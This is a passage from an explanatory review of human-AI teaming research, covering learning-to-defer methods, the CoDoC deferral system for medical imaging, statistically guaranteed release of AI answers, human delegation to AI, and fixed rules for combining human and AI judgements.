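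Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so they estimated the AI's error from the ranking of its scores rather than from the scores themselves.

### Learning to defer

The deferral rules described so far are added to a finished AI. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains the AI to account for the person's strengths and weaknesses. They showed that selective prediction with a fixed penalty for each handover is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

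Mozannar and Sontag write the aim as a loss for the whole team. Let $h(x)$ be the AI's answer, $m$ the person's answer and $y$ the truth. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it:

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,(1-r(x)) + \mathbb{1}[m \neq y]\,r(x)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over cases. The formula counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the rest. In the example, that is 70 + 50 errors in 1,000 cases, or 12%.

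A neural network can't learn from this count directly. Training changes the network in many tiny steps, and a tiny step usually changes no answers, so the count doesn't show which direction is better. Developers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that responds to small changes.

The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag propose treats "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, it rewards the network for putting probability on the true answer. If the person got that case right, it also rewards the network for putting probability on "defer". If the person got it wrong, only the true answer counts. In symbols, the loss on one case is

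$$-\log p_{y}(x) - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{defer}(x)$$

They prove that minimising this surrogate leads to the best possible deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Suppose the network's best answer to a case has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 75% chance. The trained network would put 0.60/1.75 = 34% of its probability on its best answer and 0.75/1.75 = 43% on "defer", so it would hand the case over.

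In theory, a large enough network learns the best rule whether the two parts are trained together or separately. The argument for training them together is that real networks and datasets are limited, so an AI trained to be good at everything wastes capacity on cases a person will handle.

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with an example that has two groups of cases. The person answers every case in the larger group correctly, and the AI can only separate the answers with a straight line. An AI trained alone fits a compromise between the two groups and separates the answers well in neither. With joint training, the AI can leave the larger group to the person and learn the smaller one.

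In simulations of this kind, joint training beat separately trained confidence scores by 6.4 percentage points. In an image-classification task with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, the team scored 70.1% with joint training and 62.3% without. The advantage was smaller with more data, and the two methods did about equally well at detecting hate speech.

### Records of human decisions

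Learning to defer requires, for each training case, the information the AI will see, the right answer and the person's answer. Organisations often lack the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag suggest having people answer a fraction of the cases, training a model to predict where they err, and using its predictions to fill in the rest.

They tried this with 5,000 images that crowdworkers had labelled and 50,000 that had only the right answer. A simulated person, whose answers they drew at random from the crowdworkers' labels, was right on 95.2% of images. With joint training, the human-AI team was right on 96.3%, and the AI handed over about half the images. With separately trained confidence scores, the team was right on 95.1%, no better than the person alone, though the AI handed over only about a fifth of the images.

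Past records may also not show which decision was right. A lender that offered a borrower one interest rate knows how that loan turned out but not what would have happened at another rate. The bail judges' records had the same gap for detained defendants. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) developed a method that uses such records of people's actions and their results to learn which action to take and whether a person or the algorithm should choose it. In tests that used a mixture of real and simulated human decisions, the method beat both the human alone and the algorithm alone.

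Research in this area often uses simulated people. Madras and colleagues did so because they found real decision records hard to obtain and evaluate. Tests with simulated people can show that an algorithm finds a pattern in human errors when there is one, but not whether real people's errors are predictable enough to exploit.

Deferral can also make a team treat groups of people more unequally than either member does alone. In the hate speech task, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged among those that a language model classified as African-American English and among the rest. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the AI alone and 0.03 for one of the simulated experts. When the team deferred by comparing confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.45. An organisation that checks each member for bias therefore has to check the team as well.

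A related method is meant to send fewer cases to people. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to learning to defer. In a test on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the new method matched ordinary learning to defer on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, but deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%.

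### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain the AI they buy because the manufacturer or the regulator requires it to stay unchanged. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system from Google researchers that adds a deferral rule to a finished AI.

CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It does not use the image. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each level of the AI's score, then defers to a clinician at the levels where the clinicians did better. Those levels tend to be in the middle of the score range.

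CoDoC applies the comparison rule using only the AI's score for each case. It can learn that clinicians outperform the AI when the score is 0.4, but it can't distinguish a blurred image from a clear one with the same score.

Past records often include few cases with the disease, so many different cut-offs can fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid picking a cut-off that worked by luck. Smoothing did better on new cases than a plain search for the best cut-offs when the dataset was small, and gave nearly the same results when there were plenty of past cases.

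Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from Britain and the United States and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. In the table, sensitivity is the percentage of people with the disease whom the team flags, and specificity is the percentage of people without it whom the team clears.

| Test | Team with CoDoC (sensitivity / specificity) | Clinicians alone | AI alone |
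|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, deferral to two readers | 68.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| American mammograms, second AI | 96.7 / 90.9 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 1 | 90.5 / 68.3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 90.9 / 65.6 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 2 | 89.3 / 64.2 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.5 / 62.5 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 3 | 89.2 / 67.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 |
| Tuberculosis, AI 4 | 90.6 / 70.8 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 91.9 / 67.9 |
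| Tuberculosis, AI 5 | 91.8 / 71.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 |

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC would have cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the specificities in their table imply about 20%.

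The American result looks even better, because the team beat the clinicians although the AI was far weaker than they were. But the sensitivity figures are very uncertain, because that test set contained only about 30 cancers.

The tuberculosis results show most clearly when deferral works, because five commercial AIs assessed the same people. Each AI alone did better than the radiologists. CoDoC outperformed three of the AIs and required a human reading for one in every three or four patients. With the two strongest AIs, specificity rose but sensitivity fell, and the team was not reliably better than the AI alone.

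Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule would have helped in those two cases. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score and gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves, but it still gained almost nothing.

The radiologists may still have been right on some cases where these two AIs were wrong. The check shows only that the AIs' scores did not help identify those cases. A rule that also used the image might find some of them. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

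All these results come from historical records. For each case that CoDoC deferred, Dvijotham and colleagues looked up what clinicians had decided at the time, when no AI had singled the case out. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the research as theoretical and say it did not take place in real clinical settings.

The idea has since spread to other diagnoses. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* uses a decision model to choose whether an AI or a radiologist assesses scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring. The system reduced the need for a radiologist by 74–92% on its test sets.

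### Releasing answers under a guaranteed error rate

A company may care less about dividing cases in the best way than about being sure that the answers nobody checks are good enough. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a way to test this before deployment, using a form of selective prediction with a statistical guarantee about the unchecked answers.

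In a common setup, one AI model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer. A release rule sets the minimum score and the maximum number of attempts. If no attempt reaches that score, the task goes to a human expert.

Giving the AI more attempts lets it answer more tasks, but it can also let more wrong answers through. On a set of hard financial questions with a required score of 0.90, 13% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that passed only on a later attempt.

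The method works as follows:

1. The company chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers and how confident it wants to be that the rate stays below this limit. Cho and Sun use 5% and 90%.
2. It runs the AI on trial tasks, and experts mark the answers that pass the verifier as right or wrong.
3. For each candidate rule, a statistical test asks how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. The method approves the rule only if this is very unlikely. The test is stricter when there are more candidates, since one of them could pass by luck.
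4. The company uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If the method approves none, every task goes to an expert.

Cho and Sun tested 30 candidate rules on questions about financial reports. As the number of expert evaluations rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the average share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%.

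The averages make the rise look more gradual than it was. They come from 30 repetitions, most of which either released nothing or used one strict rule that released 25% of answers. The method approved that rule in 3 repetitions with 1,000 evaluations and in 29 with 5,000. The AI was equally good throughout, and the extra evaluations mostly provided the evidence needed to use it.

Gathering that evidence takes many evaluations, even for a rule with few errors. By the test's formula, the strict rule needs about 90 evaluated answers without an error to be approved first, or about 130 with one error. These evaluations also accumulate slowly, because only a quarter of the rule's tasks produce an answer that passes.

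A rule needs more evaluations the closer its true error rate is to the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a rule with a 5% error rate needed 600 evaluations and a rule with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this steep growth, regardless of how it chooses which answers to evaluate.

On the hard questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% limit, even with 800 evaluations. The strict rule had an error rate of only 1.5% on the calibration data, and the company could not be sure that using it was right, although it would have been.

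Trusting the verifier alone would not have been safe. When Cho and Sun released answers after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, the AI answered 77–87% of the questions, but 5.7–8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring consecutive perfect scores was safe, but the AI then answered at most 1.3% of the questions.

If evaluating an answer takes an expert as long as answering the question, the system must handle about 20,700 further tasks before it saves as much expert time as 5,000 evaluations took. The guarantee also assumes that the tasks, the AI and the verifier stay the same, so a company that upgrades its model would have to start again, which is a serious limitation when developers replace models every few months.

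In the experiment, Cho and Sun used the benchmark's own answers, with corrections, in place of expert judgements. They did not measure how accurate experts would be on the questions the AI hands over, so the results establish the quality of the released answers but not whether the AI and experts together would outperform either alone.

### People are not fixed quantities

All these methods estimate human accuracy from past answers, but deferral can change that accuracy by changing the person's job. Someone who used to see 1,000 mixed cases might now see 200 hard ones. They may take more care because each case seems to matter, or tire because there are no easy cases left.

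In the example, the person has to get more than 120 of the 200 deferred cases right for the team to beat the AI. A score of 150 leaves some room for decline. If fatigue lowered it to 115, the team would do worse than the AI alone, and this would not have been predictable from the historical records.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested how people respond when an AI defers to them because its predictions are unreliable. The experiments used conservation data and varied what people learned about the deferral. People were significantly more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

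Hiding the AI's prediction on deferred cases makes sense, because the AI defers where its answer is least reliable. In the example, its answer would be wrong on 80 of the 200 deferred cases. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gain almost nothing from the AI's prediction on cases where the AI is uncertain. A designer who adds the AI's answer to a deferred case may be turning a working division of labour back into AI advice.

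People also differ from one another, so the system should also choose which person receives each case. Suppose the 200 deferred cases are half X-rays and half blood tests. One colleague gets 90 of the X-rays and 60 of the blood tests right, and the other gets 60 of the X-rays and 90 of the blood tests right. Either one alone would get 150 right. Sending each case to the colleague who is better at that type gets 180 right and raises the team's total from 880 to 910 correct.

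Gao and colleagues extend their method to teams like this by estimating each person's strengths separately. The estimates need enough past decisions from each person, which are hard to collect when staff change often. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is part of newer work on experts who vary over time. A rule based only on accuracy can also send most of the hard cases to the best person, who may then become less accurate under the load.

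Some cases are unlike anything in the records, so the system has no good basis for estimating how well the AI or the person will do. Gao and colleagues send these cases to people, reasoning that people often adapt better to new situations. They cite research on price quotes in which people did better than algorithms when the circumstances were unusual.

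## How well do people decide which cases to hand to an AI?

Delegation is the reverse of deferral. A person looks at each case first and either answers it or hands it to the AI, without seeing what the AI would say. For example, a translator might translate a contract herself and give the AI a batch of product descriptions. To delegate well, she has to judge both her own chance of getting each text right and the AI's. A deferral rule compares the same two chances, but it can use records of past answers, while the translator mostly has to rely on how sure she feels.

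If people knew exactly which of their own answers were right, they could decide which cases to hand over without knowing anything about the AI, because handing over a case they would get wrong can't lower the score. In the invented set of 1,000 cases, such a person would keep the 800 they get right and hand over the other 200. The AI gets 150 of those right, so the team scores 950, the same as the perfect selector.

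People can't tell exactly which cases they will get right, so the benefit of handing some over also depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose someone with 1,000 cases keeps the 500 they feel surest of and gives the rest to an AI. They get 420 of the kept cases right and would have got only 380 of the others, so their confidence partly tracks their accuracy. But the AI would have got 440 of the kept cases right, and it gets 410 of the rest. The team therefore gets 420 + 410 = 830 right, which is more than the person alone (800) but fewer than the AI alone (850).

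The person kept cases that were easy for both them and the AI. A stricter standard for keeping cases might help. If they kept only the 100 cases they felt surest of and got 98 right where the AI would have got 94, the team would score 854, four more than the AI alone. The team beats the AI only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases they keep, and the person's confidence is only a rough guide to that.

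Delegation also saves less work than deferral, since the person has to look at every case before deciding whether to hand it over.

### Who delegates better, people or the AI?

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested delegation from people to an AI and from the AI to people, using the same 100 images for both (*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, 2019; later published as *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, 2022). Each image showed an everyday object or an animal, and participants chose its label from ten options. The AI, an image classifier, labeled 77 of the 100 images correctly.

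In a 2018 experiment, 449 online workers classified images in three groups. The first group classified every image alone. The second could press a button to hand an image to the AI. These workers knew how accurate the AI was and earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. In the third group, the AI kept an image if its confidence in its best answer was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used the person's answer.

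In 2021, Fügener and colleagues repeated the test with low-resolution images, which were harder than those the AI had learned from.

| | Original images | Low-resolution images |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 48.1% |
| AI alone | 77% | 54% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| AI could delegate to people | 87.0% | about 63% |

Being able to hand images to the AI didn't reliably improve people's scores on either set. On the original images, the average participant would have gained three points by handing over every image.

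When the AI divided the original images, the team was far more accurate than either member alone and came close to the perfect selector's 89.9%. Working with almost anyone raised the AI's accuracy, even when the person was much less accurate than the AI, and only 3 of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone. The 63% for low-resolution images depends on the best confidence threshold, which Fügener and colleagues found afterwards, but the team beat both the people and the AI at every threshold they tried below 95%.

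People in that group classified all 100 images, though, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards which of their answers the team would have used. The result shows that the AI divided the images well, but not how people behave when an AI gives them only the images it classifies with low confidence.

### Poor self-assessment or distrust?

People might delegate badly because they distrust the AI, don't know a good strategy or misjudge their own ability. To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues asked another 453 people to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Some delegated as they liked. Others learned the rule of keeping an image only if their certainty was 4. For the rest, the computer applied this rule.

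| | Images handed to the AI | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Distrust does not seem to have been the main problem. Enforcing the rule stopped people from refusing to delegate, but it raised accuracy by only 2.7 points over free choice, and the team did no better than the AI alone. People who were only told the rule delegated about as often as those forced to follow it, so most seem to have been willing to follow it.

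Their certainty was less dependable. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people working alone had classified correctly, average certainty rose with accuracy. On the 41 harder images, it was unrelated to accuracy. People felt about as sure of images that few could classify as of images that more than half could. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they do and don't know.

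Overall, people's certainty gave some indication of their accuracy. In the free-choice group, people were right on 43% of the images they kept with a certainty of 1 and 87% of those they kept with a certainty of 4. Comparing that 87% with the AI's average of 77% doesn't show whether people should have kept those images, because the AI probably also did better on images that people found easy.

If people in the enforced group were also right on 87% of the images they kept, a rough calculation from the team's score suggests that the AI was right on about 59% of the images it received. The AI would then have been right on about 86% of the images people kept, so keeping them would have added almost nothing to the team's accuracy, as with the 500 cases above.

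A further experiment in 2021 makes it harder to rule out distrust as a reason people hand over so few cases. After each image, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. They handed over 12.4% of the images and scored 54.4%, about the same as a group without feedback (12.0% and 53.4%). In both groups, at least half the participants handed over no more than one image in 100. Handing over every image would have scored 77%.

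Fügener and colleagues link the low scores to poorer work on the recruitment platform during the pandemic, so some participants may not have been trying. Misjudging individual images can't fully explain why people who saw the AI outperform them kept nearly all the images, so reluctance or inattention probably played a part. Fügener and colleagues also suspect that some people in the enforced group overstated their certainty to avoid handing images over. Their experiments are good evidence that poor self-assessment limits the team even when people are willing to delegate, but weaker evidence that people are generally willing.

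### How people respond when the AI delegates

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) gave people distorted photographs that an AI had selected for them by comparing its own confidence with the confidence it predicted a human would have.

The 196 participants each classified 20 images. One group knew that an AI had chosen the images for them, another group also got AI-chosen images but didn't know it, and a control group got images drawn at random.

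| | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in own ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose the images, people knew | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| AI chose the images, people didn't know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The AI would have correctly classified only 60% of the images it handed to people. Across all images, the team scored 80.0%, more than the AI alone (75.8%) or people alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues lists the team at 84%, but that appears to be people's accuracy on the delegated images only. The team's gain over the AI is therefore about four points, not nine. These figures suggest the AI handed over about one image in six.

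People who knew about the delegation did no better or worse than people who didn't, which is reassuring if you worry that workers will resent an AI that assigns their tasks. But delegation didn't necessarily make anyone better at classifying images. The AI picked images that suited people, so we would expect higher scores even if they worked exactly as before. Testing whether they improved would have required a group that classified the same images mixed in with others.

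Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain in accuracy, and all of the gain in satisfaction, to people's greater confidence in their own ability. But they measured that confidence after the image task, so people may have felt capable because it had gone well. The study also lasted only about ten minutes, and a moderator or radiologist who gets hard cases all day might feel differently.

### Teaching people when to delegate

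An organisation may still want people to decide which cases to delegate, for example because they know things about a case that the AI can't see. In *AI Knowledge*, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) examine whether teaching people about AI improves their decisions. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports that people with a better understanding of AI make delegation choices that more closely match their own assessments of the task.

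Acting on assessments helps only if the assessments are good. When Fügener and colleagues taught people a rule for acting on their assessments, the improvement over letting people choose freely was small enough to be due to chance.

It may be more useful to teach people where a particular AI fails. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, people understand an AI more accurately when they learn where its errors lie, and the team then performs better. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 cases are of a recognisable kind, and the AI gets 70 of them right while the person gets 95. A person who knows this can keep those 120 and hand over the other 880, which raises the score from the AI's 850 alone to 850 − 70 + 95 = 875.

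This person only has to recognise the kind of case, not judge how sure they feel about each one. The organisation can check from past answers whether people do better on that kind.

### Writing rules instead of sorting cases

Once people know which kinds of cases the AI handles well, they can set a rule in advance for when it may act, instead of sorting cases themselves. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach, called conditional delegation, in content moderation.

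Reddit moderators already write rules for a program called AutoModerator, such as one that reports every comment containing a certain swear word. These rules are crude because people also swear when they are joking or pleased. A conditional rule reports a comment only if it contains the word and the AI also classifies it as toxic. Conditional rules can therefore use words that would be useless in ordinary rules. The word "you" worked well in a conditional rule for Wikipedia comments because the AI was good at distinguishing attacks on someone from comments that just addressed them.

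Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers, most of whom said they knew little about moderation. Each had to write at least ten rules for either Wikipedia or Reddit comments, and could search for a word to read the comments that contained it. Three-quarters of the workers saw the AI's verdict on each comment and wrote conditional rules, and some of this group also saw explanations of the verdicts. The rest wrote ordinary rules without AI. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

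The AI was trained on Wikipedia comments and performed much worse on Reddit, where its F1 score was about 0.6, compared with about 0.8 on Wikipedia. Even when it reported only the Reddit comments it was most confident about, 42% of them were harmless.

On both Wikipedia and Reddit, conditional rules produced more precise reports than the AI alone. On Wikipedia, they also beat ordinary rules on precision and on the balance of toxic over harmless comments reported. They did not reliably beat ordinary rules on Reddit, where a few insults were such strong signs of a toxic comment that reporting every comment that contained them worked about as well as asking the AI.

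One version of the tool listed the words that most often influenced the AI's verdicts. People found rules faster with the list, but on Reddit their combined rules were less precise than ordinary rules or conditional rules written without explanations. One likely reason is that the list included common swear words, which Reddit users often write in harmless comments. People seem to have adopted the suggestions without checking them.

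The Wikipedia result is complementary performance, as Lai and colleagues describe it, only if precision is the right measure. Comments that match no rule get no action, so a set of rules can be very precise and still miss most of the abuse. If missing abuse is a serious problem, the AI alone might do better than the rules. But moderators do care about precision. When Lai and colleagues ran a version of their AI without such rules on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

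Rules take some time to write, but they can then cover thousands of comments that nobody has to look at. They also need updating, since a rule that suits one version of the AI may not suit the next. And people can write rules only for conditions they can put into words. The translator may sense that the AI will get a particular sentence wrong without being able to say why.

### Delegating to language models

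Most office workers who delegate to an AI today use a language model, and it can be hard to predict where these models will fail. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises two studies of this problem. Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict how a human or a language model would do on one task from how they had done on another. People's predictions were good for humans but poor for language models. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a language model to find the same tasks difficult as humans do. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem may therefore trust it with an easier-looking one that it gets wrong.

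People who repeatedly see a model's results may learn to judge it better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer as soon as they were confident. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong interruption lost 5 points and barred the whole team from that question.

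Teams couldn't check an AI's answer before it interrupted, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it on was a form of delegation. If the human players would otherwise have earned an average of 5 points on a question, an AI's interruption was worthwhile only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of being right, ignoring the follow-up questions that a right answer unlocked. The AIs were right about 71% of the time when they answered, so muting them was not an obvious choice.

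Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. Together, the teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how the AIs would perform. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. One strong team muted so readily that it missed points its AIs would have won.

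These results are more encouraging than Fügener and colleagues' but don't overturn them. The players judged how reliable an AI was over a whole game, not whether they or the AI would do better on a single question. They were also experts at a game that rewards knowing when you know the answer, and they got immediate feedback. Gor and colleagues also had to estimate what would have happened without muting, and they couldn't know whether a human would have answered a question correctly after an AI got it wrong.

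People who are more comfortable delegating to an AI don't seem to be better at it. In a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), they were much more confident in the finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but the work scored no better on independent measures of completeness and validity.

None of these studies repeats the original comparison with a language model, so we don't know whether people would still delegate single cases as badly, or whether a language model would divide the cases any better. The image classifier succeeded because its confidence predicted well which images it would get wrong. In another part of the quiz tournament, teams saw the AIs' answers and confidence scores before giving their own final answer. When the humans and the AIs disagreed, choosing the answer by the AI's confidence worked little better than chance. A language model with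 scores like that would have trouble identifying the cases it should hand to a person.

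## Can a fixed rule combine human and AI judgements?

A person who delegates cases or reviews an AI's answers has to judge how far to trust the AI on each one. An organisation can avoid relying on that judgement by having the person and the AI answer separately, then combining their answers with a rule it set in advance. The person never sees the AI's answer, so they can't copy its mistakes or overrule it on a hunch.

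The rule still needs some basis for choosing between the answers. If it has only the two answers and each member's overall accuracy, it can do no better on the invented set of 1,000 cases than always choosing the AI's answer, which is right in 850 of them.

### Weighting answers by confidence

One solution is to collect each member's confidence along with the answer. Suppose the person is 80% sure that the answer is yes and the AI is 70% sure that it is no. The odds of yes are then 4 to 1 according to the person and 3 to 7 according to the AI. If both are calibrated, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally common, the rule can multiply the odds:

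$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{3}{7} = \frac{12}{7}$$

This is a 63% chance of yes, so the team answers yes. If both had been 80% sure of yes, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%.

In practice, people usually give only a rough confidence rating, AI systems are often overconfident, and both may be wrong on the same cases. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that learns to account for these problems from cases with known answers. Its inputs are the AI's probability for every possible label, the label the person chose, and the person's confidence (low, medium or high).

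The model assumes that each member has a hidden score for every label. These scores tend to be higher for the right label but are noisy. From the training cases, the model estimates how informative each member's scores are, how the person's scores translate into the three ratings, and how strongly the two members' scores are correlated. For a new case, it calculates which label best explains the answers and confidence levels.

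Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, each at four levels of distortion. They collected nearly 29,000 classifications from 145 people and compared them with the output of five image classifiers. The table shows how accurate a team of one person and one AI was, depending on what information the rule could use.

| Information the rule used | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
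|---|---|---|
| The two labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and the AI's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, plus a correction for categories each member tends to confuse | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The AI's confidence helped more than the person's, probably in part because the AI gave a probability for each of the 16 categories while the person rated only one answer. But a person can give a three-level rating in almost no time, and adding it to a rule that otherwise used only the labels gained five points on the most distorted images.

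### How correlated errors limit the gain

The model also shows how much a team can gain at different levels of correlation. For a yes/no question, its result reduces to a short formula. Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ measure how well the human's and the AI's scores separate the right answer from the wrong one, compared with the noise. A member's accuracy alone is $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so 80% accuracy means $d_H = 0.84$ and 85% means $d_M = 1.04$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores, the accuracy of the pair is

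$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\rho\, d_H d_M}{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

For a person with 80% accuracy and an AI with 85%, this gives:

| Correlation between the person and the AI | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% |
| 0.33 | 87.8% |
| 0.70 | 85.3% |
| 0.81 | 85.0% |

At a correlation of 0.81, the person adds nothing to the AI. The overlap of errors in the 1,000 cases corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, which would give a score of about 88%. The formula assumes the rule has finely graded scores from both members, so a person who only rates their confidence as low, medium or high would add somewhat less.

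Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter standard than complementary team performance. They require a human-AI pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs, because an organisation that can collect two answers could also get both from people or both from AIs. The human-AI pair has an advantage because its members' errors overlap less. They estimated correlations of about 0.62 between two people, 0.71 between two AIs and 0.33 between a person and an AI.

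With those correlations and the accuracies above, two people would score 82.5%, two AIs 86.9% and the mixed pair 87.8%. But if each AI were 90% accurate, two AIs would score 91.7% and the mixed pair 91.2%, so adding a person to the AI would still improve accuracy, but adding a second AI would improve it more.

The mixed pair is the best choice when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, though the gap in accuracy can be larger when their errors are less correlated. Across 320 comparisons, Steyvers and colleagues found that the mixed pair was best only within a fairly narrow range of gaps. Within that range, an AI that was less accurate than a person could still help that person more than a second person could.

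The correlations come from image classifiers and may be different between people and current language models. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models. It calculates the model's confidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under the model, so the option with the lowest perplexity gets the highest probability.

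### Asking a second person to break ties

An organisation without reliable confidence scores can ask another person instead. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule in which a person and an AI answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

In the 1,000 cases, the person and the AI agree on 750 and are right on 700 of those. The second person decides the other 250. If they get 70% of these right, that adds 175 right answers, for a team total of 875. This is complementary team performance, but it takes 1,250 human decisions, 250 more than having one person answer everything.

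The team beats the AI only if the tiebreaker gets more than 60% of the disagreements right. On a yes/no question, this rule amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI, so the team overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. The team therefore beats the AI if the people are right in more than half of those cases.

That depends on how often people make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues model this by assuming that the tiebreaker gives the same answer as the first person in some share of cases and answers independently in the rest. The tiebreaker doesn't literally copy anyone, but two people with the same training may fall for the same misleading cases. If the tiebreaker is also 80% accurate overall, the results for the 1,000 cases are:

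| Share of cases in which the tiebreaker just repeats the first person's answer | Disagreements settled correctly | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 of 250 | 900 |
| 25% | 175 of 250 | 875 |
| 50% | 150 of 250 | 850 |
| 100% | 100 of 250 | 800 |

At 50%, the second person's work adds nothing to the AI alone. At 100%, the AI's answers don't affect the result, because the tiebreaker always picks the first person's answer. An organisation might therefore do better with a tiebreaker who has different training or information, even if that person is slightly less accurate overall.

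No tiebreaker can correct the 50 cases that the first person and the AI both get wrong, because the rule accepts any answer they agree on.

### Tests of the tiebreaker rule

Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing sets of human and AI answers. For each case, they took every ordered pair of people, placed the AI's answer between the first person's and the second's, and worked out the decision the rule would have produced. They compared these decisions with those from a majority vote of three people, in which the third person votes only if the first two disagree.

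| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a three-person majority vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Forecasting world events, statistical model | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
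| Forecasting world events, language model | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The rule also needed 28–44% fewer human decisions than the majority vote and was more accurate than a majority vote of 15 people on all six tasks.

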